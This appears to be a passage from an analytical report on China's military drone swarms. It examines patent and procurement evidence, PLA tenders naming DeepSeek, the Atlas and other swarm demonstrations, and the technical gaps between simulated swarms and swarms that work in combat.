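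The Chinese total includes only defence contractors, military institutes and military-linked universities, so it leaves out ordinary drone companies. The accounts give no such limit for the American total. The comparison understates China's lead if the American total includes every applicant, because adding China's civilian companies would raise the 930. If the American total is also limited to the defence sector, the two counts are more comparable, but both leave out civilian work that an army could buy.

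The accounts disagree on the type of document. Inbox.lv calls the Chinese documents applications and the American ones patents, while Brane Space calls both filings. If all 60 American documents are granted patents, the Journal compared applications with granted patents.

### What a filing measures

In a patent application, an inventor describes an invention and lists the parts that nobody else should be allowed to use. China's patent office normally publishes the application after 18 months, or sooner if the applicant asks. An examiner decides separately whether the idea is new and inventive enough for a patent. The inventor doesn't have to build anything, and a simulation on an ordinary computer was enough for Beihang's application. Because of the publication delay, a count that starts in 2022 includes work from 2020 and misses much of the work from 2025.

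Chinese universities have had strong reasons to file patents. For years, local governments paid the fees and sometimes a bonus, and universities counted patents when they promoted staff or reviewed projects. In 2020 the education ministry, the science ministry and the patent office told universities to stop rewarding applications. In 2021 the patent office ordered local governments to end subsidies for applications by the middle of that year and to phase out other patent subsidies by 2025. Subsidies therefore explain less of the 930 filings than they would of a count from 2015, but professors who promise patents in their grant proposals still have to file them.

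In a 2022 survey, China's patent office found that about 4% of universities' invention patents had gone into production, compared with almost half of companies' patents. Owners must pay yearly fees to keep a Chinese patent in force, and a university with no product to protect may stop paying once the project is over. The United States charges its first renewal fee three and a half years after the grant, so many American patents from this period are too recent for a fair comparison of renewals.

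The same invention can also be counted several times. An applicant may split it into several applications or file it in several countries, which creates what patent offices call a family. The Chinese office also publishes the application and, later, the granted patent as separate documents. A careful count would include each family once, but it's unclear from the accounts whether the Journal's did.

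Some of the work on both sides is secret. Under a 1951 law, the American patent office can order an inventor to keep an application secret. More than 6,000 of these orders are in force, but they cover every technology and go back decades. The office issues only about a hundred new ones a year, so they can't account for a gap of 870 filings in four years. China has a separate system of secret "national defence patents", so the 930 filings probably omit its most sensitive work.

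American defence companies' habit of keeping software out of patents probably matters more. A patent reveals the method to rivals and enemies, and a company can rarely prove that someone else's classified program copies its own. A patent is also worth less when the government is the main customer, because American law lets the government and its contractors use an invention without permission, and the owner can only sue the government for payment. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2014, American courts have also rejected many software patents for claiming abstract ideas.

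### How the ratio changes if only some filings succeed

If the Chinese office grants half of the applications and the American office three quarters, roughly in line with recent rates, China would have 465 patents and the United States 45. The ratio of Chinese to American filings is 15.5, but the ratio of patents would be about 10. Other assumptions lower it further.

| Assumption | China | United States | Ratio |
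|---|---|---|---|
| Every published filing counts | 930 | 60 | 15.5 |
| China grants half, the US three quarters | 465 | 45 | 10.3 |
| China grants half, and all 60 American documents are already patents | 465 | 60 | 7.8 |
| China grants half, the US three quarters, and Chinese applicants file every invention twice | 233 | 45 | 5.2 |

If all 60 American filings were granted, China would need to approve only 6.5% of its 930 applications to have as many patents. No plausible grant rate is that low, so China leads in patents if the Journal's searches were sound. That doesn't mean it leads in working swarms. If only 4% of the Chinese filings led to products, as in the survey of universities, there would be 37 products. The true share is probably higher, because the 930 also include filings by defence contractors, but nobody has published it.

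### Why the count still matters

Rewards for filing explain why Chinese engineers apply for patents, but not why they choose swarms over other subjects. Each idea took someone months of work, which a laboratory usually had to pay for. The inventors' names also show who works with whom. Over several years, a university that files many swarm patents will train many students in the subject, and some of them will go on to work for arms makers.

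A better measure of this interest would be the share of each institution's yearly filings that concern swarms. If Beihang filed twice as many swarm patents but also twice as many patents on everything else, its interest in swarms hasn't grown. The accounts of the Journal's article give no yearly figures.

Defense News' *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026) cites a Taiwan-based analyst who thinks China may have overtaken the United States in AI for drone swarms. The patent count fits that view, but it would look much the same if American companies had better swarms and kept them secret. Records of what the PLA buys are more useful because they show where the army chose to spend its money.

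### Who wins the contracts?

In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), McFaul, Bresnick and Chou of CSET at Georgetown University studied 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. "Military-civil fusion" is China's policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into defence work. The researchers used keywords and a language model to find the notices, and they defined AI broadly to include autonomous vehicles, virtual reality and data storage as well as software that learns.

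CSET found 1,560 contract winners and looked more closely at the 338 that won at least two contracts. Of these, 243 were companies that don't report any state ownership, which CSET calls "nontraditional vendors". These vendors won more contracts than the state-owned companies or the research institutions, but the state-owned companies won much more money.

| Type of supplier, among the 338 | Total value | Average contract |
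|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Nontraditional vendors | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Research institutions | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

The old defence industry still wins the most contracts. China Electronics Technology Group, whose truck-launched drones appeared in the 2020 flight tests, won 90, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences won 92. The only nontraditional vendor to win 20 or more contracts was iFlytek Digital, which specialises in speech software. Its independence is doubtful because executives of its parent company were among the buyers when the parent sold its shares in the firm in 2021. McFaul and colleagues accept that many of the other vendors almost certainly have hidden or informal ties to the state.

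The Seven Sons won 114 contracts, about 4% of the total. Northwestern Polytechnical University led with 33, and Beihang was also among the 15 most successful suppliers. These awards are better evidence of military interest than patents, since the PLA chose the work and paid for it. At least one directly concerns swarms. Harbin Engineering University won a contract to model how a group of underwater drones could reorganise its mission while keeping formation.

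An institution that patents drone swarm technology may win military contracts for other kinds of work. The Institute of Automation, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, holds patents on drone groups and air combat and won five of the contracts. McFaul and colleagues describe two of the five, one for processing sound recordings and one for recognising magnetic signals.

The 2,090 notices that give a price add up to $535.5 million, less than a thousandth of two years' military spending at $300 billion a year. The PLA buys its most sensitive equipment in secret, so a large swarm programme could be missing altogether from these public notices.

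The number of awards grew by 20%, from 1,039 between May and December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, although the study gives the increase as 16%. Their value rose by 12.5%. The researchers found that each of the three types of supplier won just over 60% of the contracts it bid for, and suggest that state-owned companies now face real competition. But each notice lists only the three best bids, so the data don't include the failed bids of a small company that keeps finishing fourth.

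### What does the PLA ask for?

A buyer issues a request for proposals near the beginning of a purchase and makes an award near the end. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 requests for proposals from the same two years.

The study concentrated on command, communications, intelligence and targeting, and largely left out robots and autonomous vehicles, which the researchers plan to cover later. It is therefore a poor guide to how many swarms the PLA wants, but it describes some of the systems a swarm would need. One request was for software to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for ways to pass data within mixed groups of unmanned vehicles, or to combine different sensors to track several moving objects, such as the drones in an enemy swarm.

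Finding American ships and submarines was a constant theme, as was software that helps officers make decisions. The PLA may want such software partly because it distrusts its officers' judgement. Many requests were more ordinary, and one for guarding a base listed over 1,000 cameras, more than 250 drones and more than 130 pairs of translation glasses.

The PLA also asked for deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos, images or recordings made with AI. One unit wanted a searchable library of material in at least ten languages, with tools to replace people's faces and heads in videos. Another request was for portable deepfake systems for use in Tibet, and a third combined such systems with loudspeakers and drones that broadcast messages. The army also wants to protect itself from deepfakes, and one request specified four models for detecting them and three datasets for testing those models.

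Budgets were mostly small and deadlines short, often three to six months. Probasco and colleagues think this suggests the PLA is experimenting, trying many things cheaply and expecting some to fail. They found no requests for major weapons systems. They couldn't tell which requests led to something that worked, or whether any unit adopted it.

Dividing the 2,857 awards by the 9,000 requests does not give a success rate. The requests include early notices of intent and calls for price quotations, so one purchase can produce several documents. An award in early 2023 may also answer a request from 2022. An award shows that the PLA chose a supplier, but not whether the supplier delivered.

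### Tenders that name DeepSeek

DeepSeek is a Chinese company whose AI language models anyone can download and run. When a military unit specifies one of these models, the company may not be involved in the project or even know about it.

Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of procurement documents from a six-month period requesting tools based on DeepSeek's models. Private companies won most of the contracts. These documents are a tiny fraction of the notices on the PLA's procurement site, which posts around 25,000 a day, and Cheung and Lau acknowledge that notices for military AI are relatively few. Reuters, in a report carried by the Taipei Times (2025), could not verify all the tenders they had seen.

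In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe one request that directly concerns swarms. It was for a system to command an "unmanned cluster" with help from a DeepSeek model. They don't explain what the model would do. It could turn an officer's order into a list of tasks, which suits a language model, or it could help coordinate the vehicles in action, which would require much faster and more reliable answers. Other requests they cite involve translation, flight-path analysis and "psychological attack".

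Chinese military researchers disagree about how well these models would work. Some at the National University of Defense Technology praise them for needing little computing power and recommend them for drones and electronic warfare. According to Cheung and Lau, experts at the army's artillery and air defence academy consider DeepSeek's R1 model too large for small machines and prefer V3, which they describe as more compact. That description is puzzling because the original R1 and V3 have the same number of parameters, the learned values that determine a model's size. The academy's experts also warn that V3 reasons less deeply and sometimes assigns targets too aggressively, which is a more serious objection than size for a system that might command armed drones.

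The PLA's interest in DeepSeek has continued. In November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives reported on purchasing records that specify models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, another Chinese developer, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). A notice dated July 10 asked for DeepSeek in a cyber range, a closed network where soldiers practise attacking and defending computers. The notice used the phrases "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", which McFaul and Bresnick also quote from a notice of March 2025. The PLA may have advertised one project twice, so even the number of documents that name DeepSeek may exceed the number of projects. The committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

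### The 400-decibel weapon

The strangest item on the Journal's list is an unmanned vehicle with a 400-decibel sound weapon. Brane Space is the only open account that gives the figure. Probasco and colleagues don't mention the weapon, perhaps because they left most ground vehicles for a later study. They also don't cite individual requests, and the original requests are no longer online, so an outsider can't trace the error.

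The limit of about 194 decibels for an ordinary sound wave comes from air pressure. The decibel scale compares the pressure of a sound with that of the faintest sound people can hear, which is 20 millionths of a pascal:

L = 20 · log₁₀(p / 0.00002)

Here L is the level in decibels and p is the sound's pressure in pascals. A sound wave alternately squeezes and thins the air. The air can't get thinner than a vacuum, so an undistorted wave can't swing further than normal air pressure, about 101,325 pascals, in either direction. The formula then gives a limit of 194 decibels, or about 191 if p is the wave's average strength (its root mean square) rather than its peak.

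An explosion can exceed 194 decibels because pressure can rise further above normal than it can fall below it, but this produces a shock wave rather than ordinary sound. Even a shock wave would be far below 400 decibels. Every 20 decibels multiplies the pressure by ten, so 400 decibels corresponds to 2,000 trillion pascals, which is about 20 billion times normal air pressure and more than 5,000 times the pressure at the centre of the Earth.

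The weapon wouldn't need a sound level anywhere near the one specified. Blast waves begin to rupture eardrums at around 35,000 pascals, or 185 decibels. The powerful loudhailers that navies use to warn off boats reach about 160 decibels at one metre, and the level falls quickly with distance. A company might therefore offer the PLA a very loud vehicle, but none could meet the specification. If the army did publish the number, nobody had checked it against a textbook or a prototype.

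## Which drone swarms has China shown in use?

China has shown its drone swarms at exhibitions, in short films and in exercises, but no public report describes one in combat. The best-known figures, 96 and 200 drones per operator, come from the state broadcaster CCTV and the developers. Nobody outside China has published a count of airborne drones that matches either figure.

| Date | Developer | What viewers could see | What the developer or state media claimed |
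|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | China Electronics Technology Group | The Swarm-2 launch vehicle at an airshow | 48 drones per vehicle |
| January 20, 2026 | National University of Defense Technology | Researchers watching several drones on a screen | More than 200 drones for one person |
| March 25, 2026 | China Electronics Technology Group | Launches, drones in flight and one strike | 96 drones for one operator |
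| December 2026 | Several state-owned companies | Launch vehicles and aircraft at an airshow | About 100 air and ground machines for a dozen or so people |

### The launch vehicles

The Swarm-2 vehicle debuted at the Zhuhai airshow in November 2024. It carries 48 fixed-wing drones, according to CCTV's *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026), the text and shot list for a later film. Another vehicle, Swarm-1, can also carry 48 drones, according to 3DTested's *China reveals 200-strong AI drone swarm*, which relies on the South China Morning Post.

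Each of these trucks carries 48 drones, so a swarm of more than 200 needs at least five trucks. China Electronics Technology Group already had a 48-drone truck in the flight tests reported in 2020, and state television showed a launcher for up to 200 drones in 2021. The claimed size of the swarms has changed little since then, and the newer claims are mostly about how much the drones do on their own.

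Drones also flew in coordinated swarms at the 2024 airshow, using Hongshan, a control system from a subsidiary of the state-owned China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation. Liang (2026) mentions these flights in *Upgraded China-made autonomous mission management system to debut at Airshow China 2026* but doesn't say how many drones took part.

### One person and 200 drones

CCTV broadcast the test by the PLA's National University of Defense Technology on January 20, 2026, according to Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026) of the Asia Society, an American organisation. The Journal's article appeared online four days later.

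According to the Indian broadcaster NDTV, which drew on a South China Morning Post report, the footage showed researchers monitoring "multiple drones" on a screen. CCTV reported that one person "can control" more than 200 drones launched from several vehicles, but its report doesn't establish that anyone flew that many on camera.

DroneXL (2026) soon dropped this distinction, describing the broadcast as footage of one operator directing 200 drones. It added that American systems had not publicly matched that scale. The American experiment with one operator and 130 robots was smaller, but its number is better documented.

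Xiang Xiaojia, a researcher at the university, told CCTV that every drone carries its own algorithm and that the drones cooperate through "autonomous negotiation". Each can switch between scouting, distracting the enemy and attacking. The developers used simulators and real flights to train the software "offline", which normally means before the mission. They also reported a test in which drones planned their own paths and searched an area under electronic interference.

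Real flights make this stronger evidence than a simulation alone. But the accounts don't include the date or place of the test, the number of flights, the operator's orders or how often the drones failed. Without the orders, an outsider can't tell whether the operator or the drones assigned the roles.

### Atlas

Atlas consists of three vehicles: the Swarm-2 launcher, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. On March 25, 2026, CCTV released what it called the first demonstration of the full process. The developers set out three targets that looked alike at a test range. Atlas had to pick out the one that represented a command vehicle, launch its drones and hit it.

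The 79-second film shows launches, an operator at work, screens, drones in flight, one strike and an animation of a swarm. CCTV does not say how many drones were launched. The claim that a single operator can control up to 96 drones appears only in the text, and 96 is the number that two Swarm-2 vehicles carry.

It is unclear whether 96 is the number of drones that one operator can control or the number that one command vehicle can control. Army Recognition's *China’s New Atlas Drone Swarm System Demonstrates How Algorithm-Driven Warfare Becomes Operational* repeats both claims without resolving the difference, and cites the Global Times for the one about the vehicle. The vehicle claim is weaker because a vehicle can hold several people.

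The order of events is also unclear. In CCTV's text, Atlas identifies the command vehicle and then opens the launcher. But in the film, an engineer named Zhang Wei says, "Our drone swarm has autonomously identified the command vehicle." Both accounts could be right if scout drones were already flying when the attack drones took off, but CCTV doesn't describe an earlier launch.

A system choosing at random among three targets would have found the command vehicle one time in three. Random choices would be correct five times in a row only once in 243 attempts, so five successful trials would have been much stronger evidence than one. It would also help to know whether the software had seen the same three targets in training, and whether any of them moved.

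Army Recognition reasonably considers the film more meaningful than an exhibition stand because it links reconnaissance, launch and attack in one sequence. But the sequence could have been edited together from different flights, and Army Recognition's only source for the demonstration was Chinese state media.

Seth Hosford of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, gives the developers somewhat more credit. Hosford (2026), in *China’s Civil-Military Drone Fusion*, quotes engineers who told CCTV that the drones could finish a mission together "even with zero signal". He finds this more believable because civilian Chinese companies make similar claims. One of them, Xuzhou Shuotai Technology, advertises a camera module with "autonomous target recognition" for small quadrotors, though this is also a seller's claim. Such a product makes it plausible that a drone could recognise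 a vehicle, but it isn't evidence about whether 96 drones can coordinate.

### From launch to attack

CCTV's accounts of Atlas and the university's test fit together into a rough sequence, although they describe two different systems.

1. **Choosing the drones.** The mix of drones and the order of launch depend on the mission. Scouts can go first, or electronic-warfare drones can fly ahead of the attackers to disrupt the defences. CCTV doesn't name who decides this, but it is presumably a person.
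2. **Launching.** A Swarm-2 vehicle releases one drone every three seconds, to keep them safely apart.
3. **Forming up.** CCTV attributes this step to the drones. They exchange information, adjust their positions, allow for gusts and avoid one another.
4. **Dividing the work.** In the university's system, the drones negotiate their roles. Some scout, some jam or act as decoys, and others attack.
5. **Finding the target.** Zhang credits the swarm with this step.
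6. **Attacking.** Zhang calls the strike "autonomous". The film includes an operator at work, but CCTV doesn't explain whether that person approved the strike.

The drones described as "launched simultaneously" leave each truck at three-second intervals, so the 48th takes off 141 seconds after the first. CCTV does not give their speed, but at 30 metres per second the first would be more than four kilometres away by then, unless it circled to wait for the rest. Several trucks can launch at the same time, so two trucks can launch 96 drones in the time one takes to launch 48.

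The drones in a swarm divide the work among themselves, and this most clearly separates a swarm from a large salvo. It is hard to show on film, because footage of the drones, like footage of the robot wolves, could look the same if an operator had assigned the jobs. In a convincing demonstration, testers would remove some drones without warning and publish the operator's commands alongside the remaining drones' new roles.

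On this account, the operator works more like a commander than a pilot. That makes it easier to believe that one person can control 96 drones, but it also means the control is more limited. If the drones finish a mission with no signal, as the engineers told CCTV, the operator has no control over them while the signal is out.

### Exercises and a typhoon

The PLA's exercises are another kind of evidence, since they are meant to train soldiers rather than sell a product. On January 4, 2026, CCTV showed a navy unit defending against several waves of attack drones. A "blue force" playing the enemy flew the drones very low towards targets at sea, and a "red force" responded with missiles and other shipboard defences.

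According to Morris and colleagues, the PLA now includes drone warfare in its annual training requirements instead of limiting it to one-off exercises. This change is significant because an army that practises something every year learns what fails. But the January drill doesn't show that the PLA has a working swarm, because people could have flown the blue force's drones individually and timed the waves by radio.

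The clearest example of a swarm in practical use is civilian. In July 2026, CCTV reported that Chinese meteorologists had used drone swarms to observe Typhoon Noul throughout its landfall, the first time China had covered a typhoon's whole passage this way. A typhoon is a harsher test of flying in wind than a fine day at a test range, but it doesn't test how a swarm copes with an enemy that shoots and chooses its tactics. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) recounts the report but doesn't give the number of drones or how many came back.

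### Five capabilities to judge

Liang mainly discusses an article published on September 6, 2026 by a research institute of China Electronics Technology Group, apparently the one where Zhang Wei, the engineer in the Atlas film, works. The institute warned that people are easily impressed by "hundreds of drones flying together", and that looking impressive is not the same as being effective in combat. It named five capabilities for judging a swarm and admitted a gap in each.

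| Capability | Progress the institute claims | Gap it admits | Evidence in the Atlas film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivability | Swarms of similar drones recover from losses, broken links and interference | Mixed swarms under heavy interference | No losses shown |
| Situational awareness | Drones combine their data to locate targets and see through camouflage | Small targets in cluttered surroundings | One target picked out of three |
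| Planning and decisions | Large fixed-wing swarms change formation, plan routes and divide tasks | New tactics, and adapting to an opponent | Drones in flight, but no opponent |
| Carrying out the mission | A full sequence from reconnaissance to strike and damage assessment | Air, land and sea machines working together, and joint operations between services | One strike |
| Learning | Software improves through reinforcement learning and practice against opponents | Learning entirely by itself during operations | None |

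The institute belongs to a company that sells swarms, so its claims of progress deserve caution, especially as it gives no figures to support them. Its admissions of weakness are more credible because a seller has little reason to invent them, although listing unsolved problems may help the institute get research funding.

The institute also criticised its own industry for duplicating projects and focusing too much on hype. It called for common standards and more realistic drills. It described China as moving from isolated experiments and small demonstrations towards systematic deployment, which suggests that deployment is still at an early stage. None of the accounts of Atlas names a military unit that operates it.

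The Chinese air force opened its anniversary celebrations in November 2026 with a 2,000-drone show, according to Xinhua's *Chinese Air Force anniversary celebrations kick off with 2,000-drone show* (2026). That is about ten times the number of drones in the university's claim, but an ordinary light show requires none of the five capabilities, so a swarm's size alone is little evidence of them.

### Zhuhai in December 2026

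The next Zhuhai airshow opened on December 7, 2026, and was due to run until December 13. Zhao (2026), in *Combat drones to star at Zhuhai show*, calls it the only regular event where the public can look closely at Chinese military hardware, particularly models for export. The organisers added a separate zone for unmanned equipment. Visitors can confirm that a launcher exists and count its compartments, but they can't check what its software does. Defense News' *The PLA super-sizes its weapons displays it at China’s biennial air show* (2026) points out that the show is also meant to impress foreign governments and attract buyers.

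The exhibit closest to a large swarm was an "unmanned autonomous platoon". According to China Youth Daily's *无人装备成为中国航展“明星展品”* (2026), a dozen or so people can control about a hundred air and ground machines from consoles in vehicles, aided by special glasses. That is roughly eight machines per person, compared with 96 for Atlas and more than 200 for the university's test. The lower ratio may be more realistic because drones and ground robots move at different speeds and meet different obstacles. The institute acknowledges in its article that mixed groups lag behind swarms of similar drones.

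Two all-terrain unmanned vehicles each held 16 small attack drones with anti-armour warheads. 央视网's *“肚子里”藏16架无人机！珠海航展这台无人战车威力太强* (2026), a video from CCTV's website, presents the combination as a vehicle carrying a swarm. But it describes the drones as remotely controlled and doesn't mention coordination between them, so they could attack together without being a swarm.

The aircraft maker AVIC showed two cheap, expendable drones designed to fly at or near jet speed, the Cloud Shadow-500 and the smaller Cloud Shadow-200, which can carry 100 and 50 kilograms respectively. Huanqiu reported that both can coordinate intelligently as swarms. It said the larger one has a combat management system that senses the battlefield, combines intelligence by itself and quickly works out tactics. That drone cruises at half the speed of sound and follows a planned route using satellite navigation and inertial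 navigation, which tracks its own movements. Huanqiu doesn't explain how the drones would divide tasks among themselves, though a hundred of them could exhaust an air defence or act as decoys without communicating with each other.

Hongshan returned with an upgrade that adds ground vehicles, boats and defences against drones. Its maker planned to send commands from the airshow to a base in Inner Mongolia, about 2,600 kilometres away. This would test the communications link, but it would not fully test how the machines coordinate. Liang writes that they would complete the whole operation through "closed-loop simulation", so at least part of the battle would be simulated.

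In a Global Times commentary on the show's opening day, military commentator Shi Hong emphasised systems that combine many machines and work alongside crewed forces. The first reports fit that description, but none gives a count of swarm drones in flight.

### Do these systems use the animal algorithms?

No public evidence connects Swarm-1, Swarm-2 or Atlas to Beihang's work on hawks and pigeons, or to the coyote and wolf methods. CCTV's text on Atlas doesn't mention an animal model, and neither do the accounts of the university's test or of the institute's article. Curry implied a link but offered no evidence. The official descriptions refer to an animal only in the ordinary Chinese word for a drone swarm, *fengqun*, which literally means a swarm of bees and isn't evidence of how the software works.

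Some of the drones' behaviour resembles flocking. Drones that keep their distance from one another and hold a formation could be following rules like those Craig Reynolds wrote for flocks, but they could equally be using standard methods of formation control and collision avoidance. Viewers can't tell which from a film.

A better clue is the institute's list of gaps, which describes formation flying and task division as mastered but adapting to an opponent, or "adaptive game optimization", as still under exploration. Beihang's contests between hawks and pigeons belong to the second area. If the institute is right about the state of the field, such hunting tactics are among the parts least likely to be in a finished Chinese swarm. This evidence is indirect, since the developers don't publish their code and one company may not know what another has built. A contract between Beihang and a swarm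 maker, or a patent with inventors from both, would be much stronger evidence.

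## What separates a simulated swarm from one that works in combat?

The Journal's article raises two connected difficulties. Justin Bradley points out that it is hard to get algorithms to work on real drones, and the swarms depend on radio links. A simulator can give each drone the exact position of every other, but a real drone has to measure those positions or receive them by radio, and either way the information is late and slightly wrong.

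### Seeing friends and enemies

*Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs* (Choi, Ko and colleagues, 2026) measured how well small drones can detect one another with lidar, a sensor that times reflected laser pulses. Beyond about 10 metres, too few pulses came back for reliable detection. Two drones flying head-on at 10 metres per second each would close that distance in half a second. The software used in the study needed about 0.2 seconds to process data on neighbouring drones, which would leave about 0.3 seconds to turn away.

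The lidar found every drone that was within range and in view, and 99.2% of its detections were correct. But the team had put reflective tape on all sides of the drones to make them easy to recognise, which an enemy won't do. Cameras don't need tape, but they work poorly in glare, shadow and darkness, and they can lose a fast target. In an experiment in *AgilePE* (2026), one drone chased another around an empty indoor arena and had it in view 64% of the time on average.

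Telling friend from foe is harder than detecting a drone, especially when friends outnumber enemies. Suppose a recognition program is right 95% of the time, and a drone meets 100 friendly aircraft and 10 hostile ones. The program will identify nine or ten of the enemies but also mistake five friends for enemies, so about a third of the aircraft it labels hostile will be friendly. Friendly drones could identify themselves by radio, but this won't work if the radio link fails.

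### The number of links

If every drone in a swarm of n has a direct link to every other, the number of links is:

n(n − 1) / 2

A swarm of n drones has n(n − 1) / 2 possible links, because each drone can link to n − 1 others and each link is shared by two drones. Doubling the swarm roughly quadruples the number of links. If each drone exchanges data with only six neighbours, there are 6n / 2, or 3n, links, and doubling the swarm only doubles that number.

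| Drones | Links if all are connected | Links with six neighbours each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 30 |
| 48 | 1,128 | 144 |
| 96 | 4,560 | 288 |
| 200 | 19,900 | 600 |

A radio message can reach many drones at once, so 200 drones wouldn't need to send 19,900 separate messages, but they would still have to share the airwaves. If each reported its position ten times a second on one channel, the channel would have to carry 2,000 messages a second, leaving half a millisecond for each. Short-range radios reduce this load because drones at opposite ends of the swarm can transmit at the same time without interfering with each other.

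The drawback is that messages then have to pass from neighbour to neighbour. In a square of 14 by 14 drones, a message that travels along the rows and columns needs 26 steps to get from one corner to the opposite corner. At 20 milliseconds per step, that takes about half a second, during which a drone flying at 30 metres per second moves about 16 metres. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the message gets through only 77% of the time. Resending lost messages improves the odds but adds delay.

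Flocking copes with this fairly well, since a drone only needs to know what its neighbours are doing. Dividing up targets is harder, because two drones at opposite ends of the swarm might choose the same one.

Jamming makes both problems worse. A jammer fills the airwaves with noise, so receivers can't pick out messages. Links between nearby drones tend to survive longer than those between distant ones because the signal is stronger at close range. When a drone goes silent, its partners can't tell whether it has crashed or only lost radio contact. They may send a second drone to do a job the first is still doing, or leave the job undone because they wrongly assume the first is still flying.

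### Flying without messages

One solution is to do without radio. Choi and colleagues, whose funders included South Korea's defence procurement agency, flew five drones that exchanged no messages and used no satellite positioning. One drone knew the route, and the other four didn't know the destination or which drone was the leader. A program trained by reinforcement learning kept those four close to their neighbours and away from obstacles.

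The team used two of Craig Reynolds's three flocking rules and deliberately left out alignment, which makes each follower match the average direction of its neighbours. If the leader turns sharply, followers using that rule will respond too weakly and may lose it, while followers that simply steer to stay close will be drawn after it.

The five drones flew through two indoor and three outdoor courses, including a patch of low forest, without a collision, but they flew each course only once. A swarm that fails on 30% of its flights still has about a 17% chance of completing all five.

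In simulations with 100 trials of each scenario, when the gaps between obstacles were as narrow as 5 metres, the swarm succeeded in 97% of trials with four followers but only 46% with ten. The lidar's field of view is mostly upwards and extends only 7 degrees below the horizontal, so the drones stay at similar heights to keep one another in view, and a larger swarm spreads sideways. With ten followers, the swarm was about 4.6 metres wide, which left almost no room in a 5-metre gap.

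The real swarm was also more spread out than the simulated one. The outermost of the five simulated drones was on average about 1.5 metres from the centre of the group, compared with 2.3 to 2.9 metres in the real flights, so five real drones took up at least as much room as eleven simulated ones. The real courses had different layouts, which may explain part of the difference.

In *Perception-Aware Multi-UAV Implicit Coordination in the Wild*, Boldrer, Kamler and colleagues (2026) also coordinated drones without having them exchange messages. They argue that delays and lost messages can cause collisions, and that a shared network is a single point of failure. Their drones instead follow common rules, such as favouring the same side when they get in each other's way, as pedestrians might. In the most cluttered simulations, with gaps of about a metre, the drones reached the goal in every run,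 compared with at most 20% of runs for either of two earlier methods. The team then flew three drones in a real forest.

Following another aircraft is somewhat harder. In *Visibility-Aware Cooperative Tracking with Decentralized LiDAR-Based Aerial Swarms* (2025), four drones followed a fifth that wasn't trying to escape. They flew through dense forest at up to 3 metres per second, about the speed of a jogger, without colliding or losing sight of it. They spread out around it so that trees wouldn't block their view.

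### How real flight differs from the simulation

Even a swarm with good position data can behave differently in the air than in simulation. In *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms* (2025), Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues flew ten drones outdoors near Bordeaux in gusts of up to 33 kilometres per hour. Each drone responded to only two neighbours, using rules the French team had derived from schools of fish. A single setting controlled how strongly the drones copied their neighbours' direction. They milled about in a loose group when it was low and all flew the same way when it was high.

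An unstable range lay between the two, in which the group kept changing direction. In simulation this range was 0.05 to 0.075, and the drones were fully aligned by 0.1. In real flight it was 0.1 to 0.2, so an engineer who chose 0.1 based on the simulation would have got an unstable group.

Verdoucq and colleagues attribute the shift mainly to their simplified model of a drone, which approaches each commanded position with a fixed lag. They blame late and lost messages, wind and gusts for the extra noise in the real flights. In simulation, groups in the unstable range recovered faster after an intruder flew at them. But their sensitivity also makes them more vulnerable to measurement errors, so a commander would have to choose between a swarm that reacts quickly and one that flies steadily.

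The ten drones were less independent than their decentralised, fish-based rules suggest. They located themselves to within about 10 centimetres using satellite receivers corrected by a ground station, and didn't see one another. A control centre on the ground relayed every command, so an enemy could have stopped the whole group by cutting it off from the centre.

The gap between simulation and flight is measurable even for one drone. In *ASTER* (2026), a quadrotor with a hanging load flew a loop in 1.34 seconds, 37% longer than the 0.98 seconds it took in simulation. For two loops, the difference was 9%. Both are good results for a program that had never flown a real drone. But at 30 metres per second, a drone that arrived 0.36 seconds late would be more than 10 metres out of position, which matters if several drones are supposed to arrive together.

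### Computing power and batteries

A small drone has to carry its own computer and battery. *SwarmNxt* (2026), an open research platform, flew four drones that avoided obstacles using their own cameras, with no collisions in 30 minutes of total flight time. Estimating distances from the images took up nearly all of each drone's graphics processor, leaving no room for other vision software, such as target recognition. The drones also relied on motion capture, a system of fixed cameras that tracks every aircraft from outside, because existing methods for working out their positions on board were too slow or inaccurate for fast flight in a group.

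Tracking more neighbours also takes more computation. In Choi and colleagues' system, this computation grows with the square of the number of laser points, so they limited each drone to six neighbours. In simulations with ten followers and narrow gaps, raising the limit from five to six increased the success rate from 26% to 46%, but raising it from six to ten added only four percentage points.

Batteries limit both missions and experiments. Verdoucq's quadrotors can nominally fly for 25 minutes, but their runs lasted only 15 to 20. Fixed-wing drones like those in China's truck-launched swarms generally fly farther because their wings provide lift, but they can't hover while they wait for a message or a better view.

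### Opponents that adapt

Unlike wind, an enemy learns from its failures. Engineers often imitate this by training two programs against each other. In *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games*, Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues (2025) explain that because each program's opponent keeps changing, it may forget how to beat older tactics, and the two can cycle through the same tactics, as in rock-paper-scissors. The team saved earlier opponents and trained each new program against all of them, which gave better results than training against only the latest one. They then flew the programs on two 40-gram drones 42 times.

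In *AgilePE*, the ranking of the evaders depended on which pursuer they faced. Success against one opponent is therefore weak evidence of success against another, which is a reason to be cautious about Beihang's results with hawks and pigeons.

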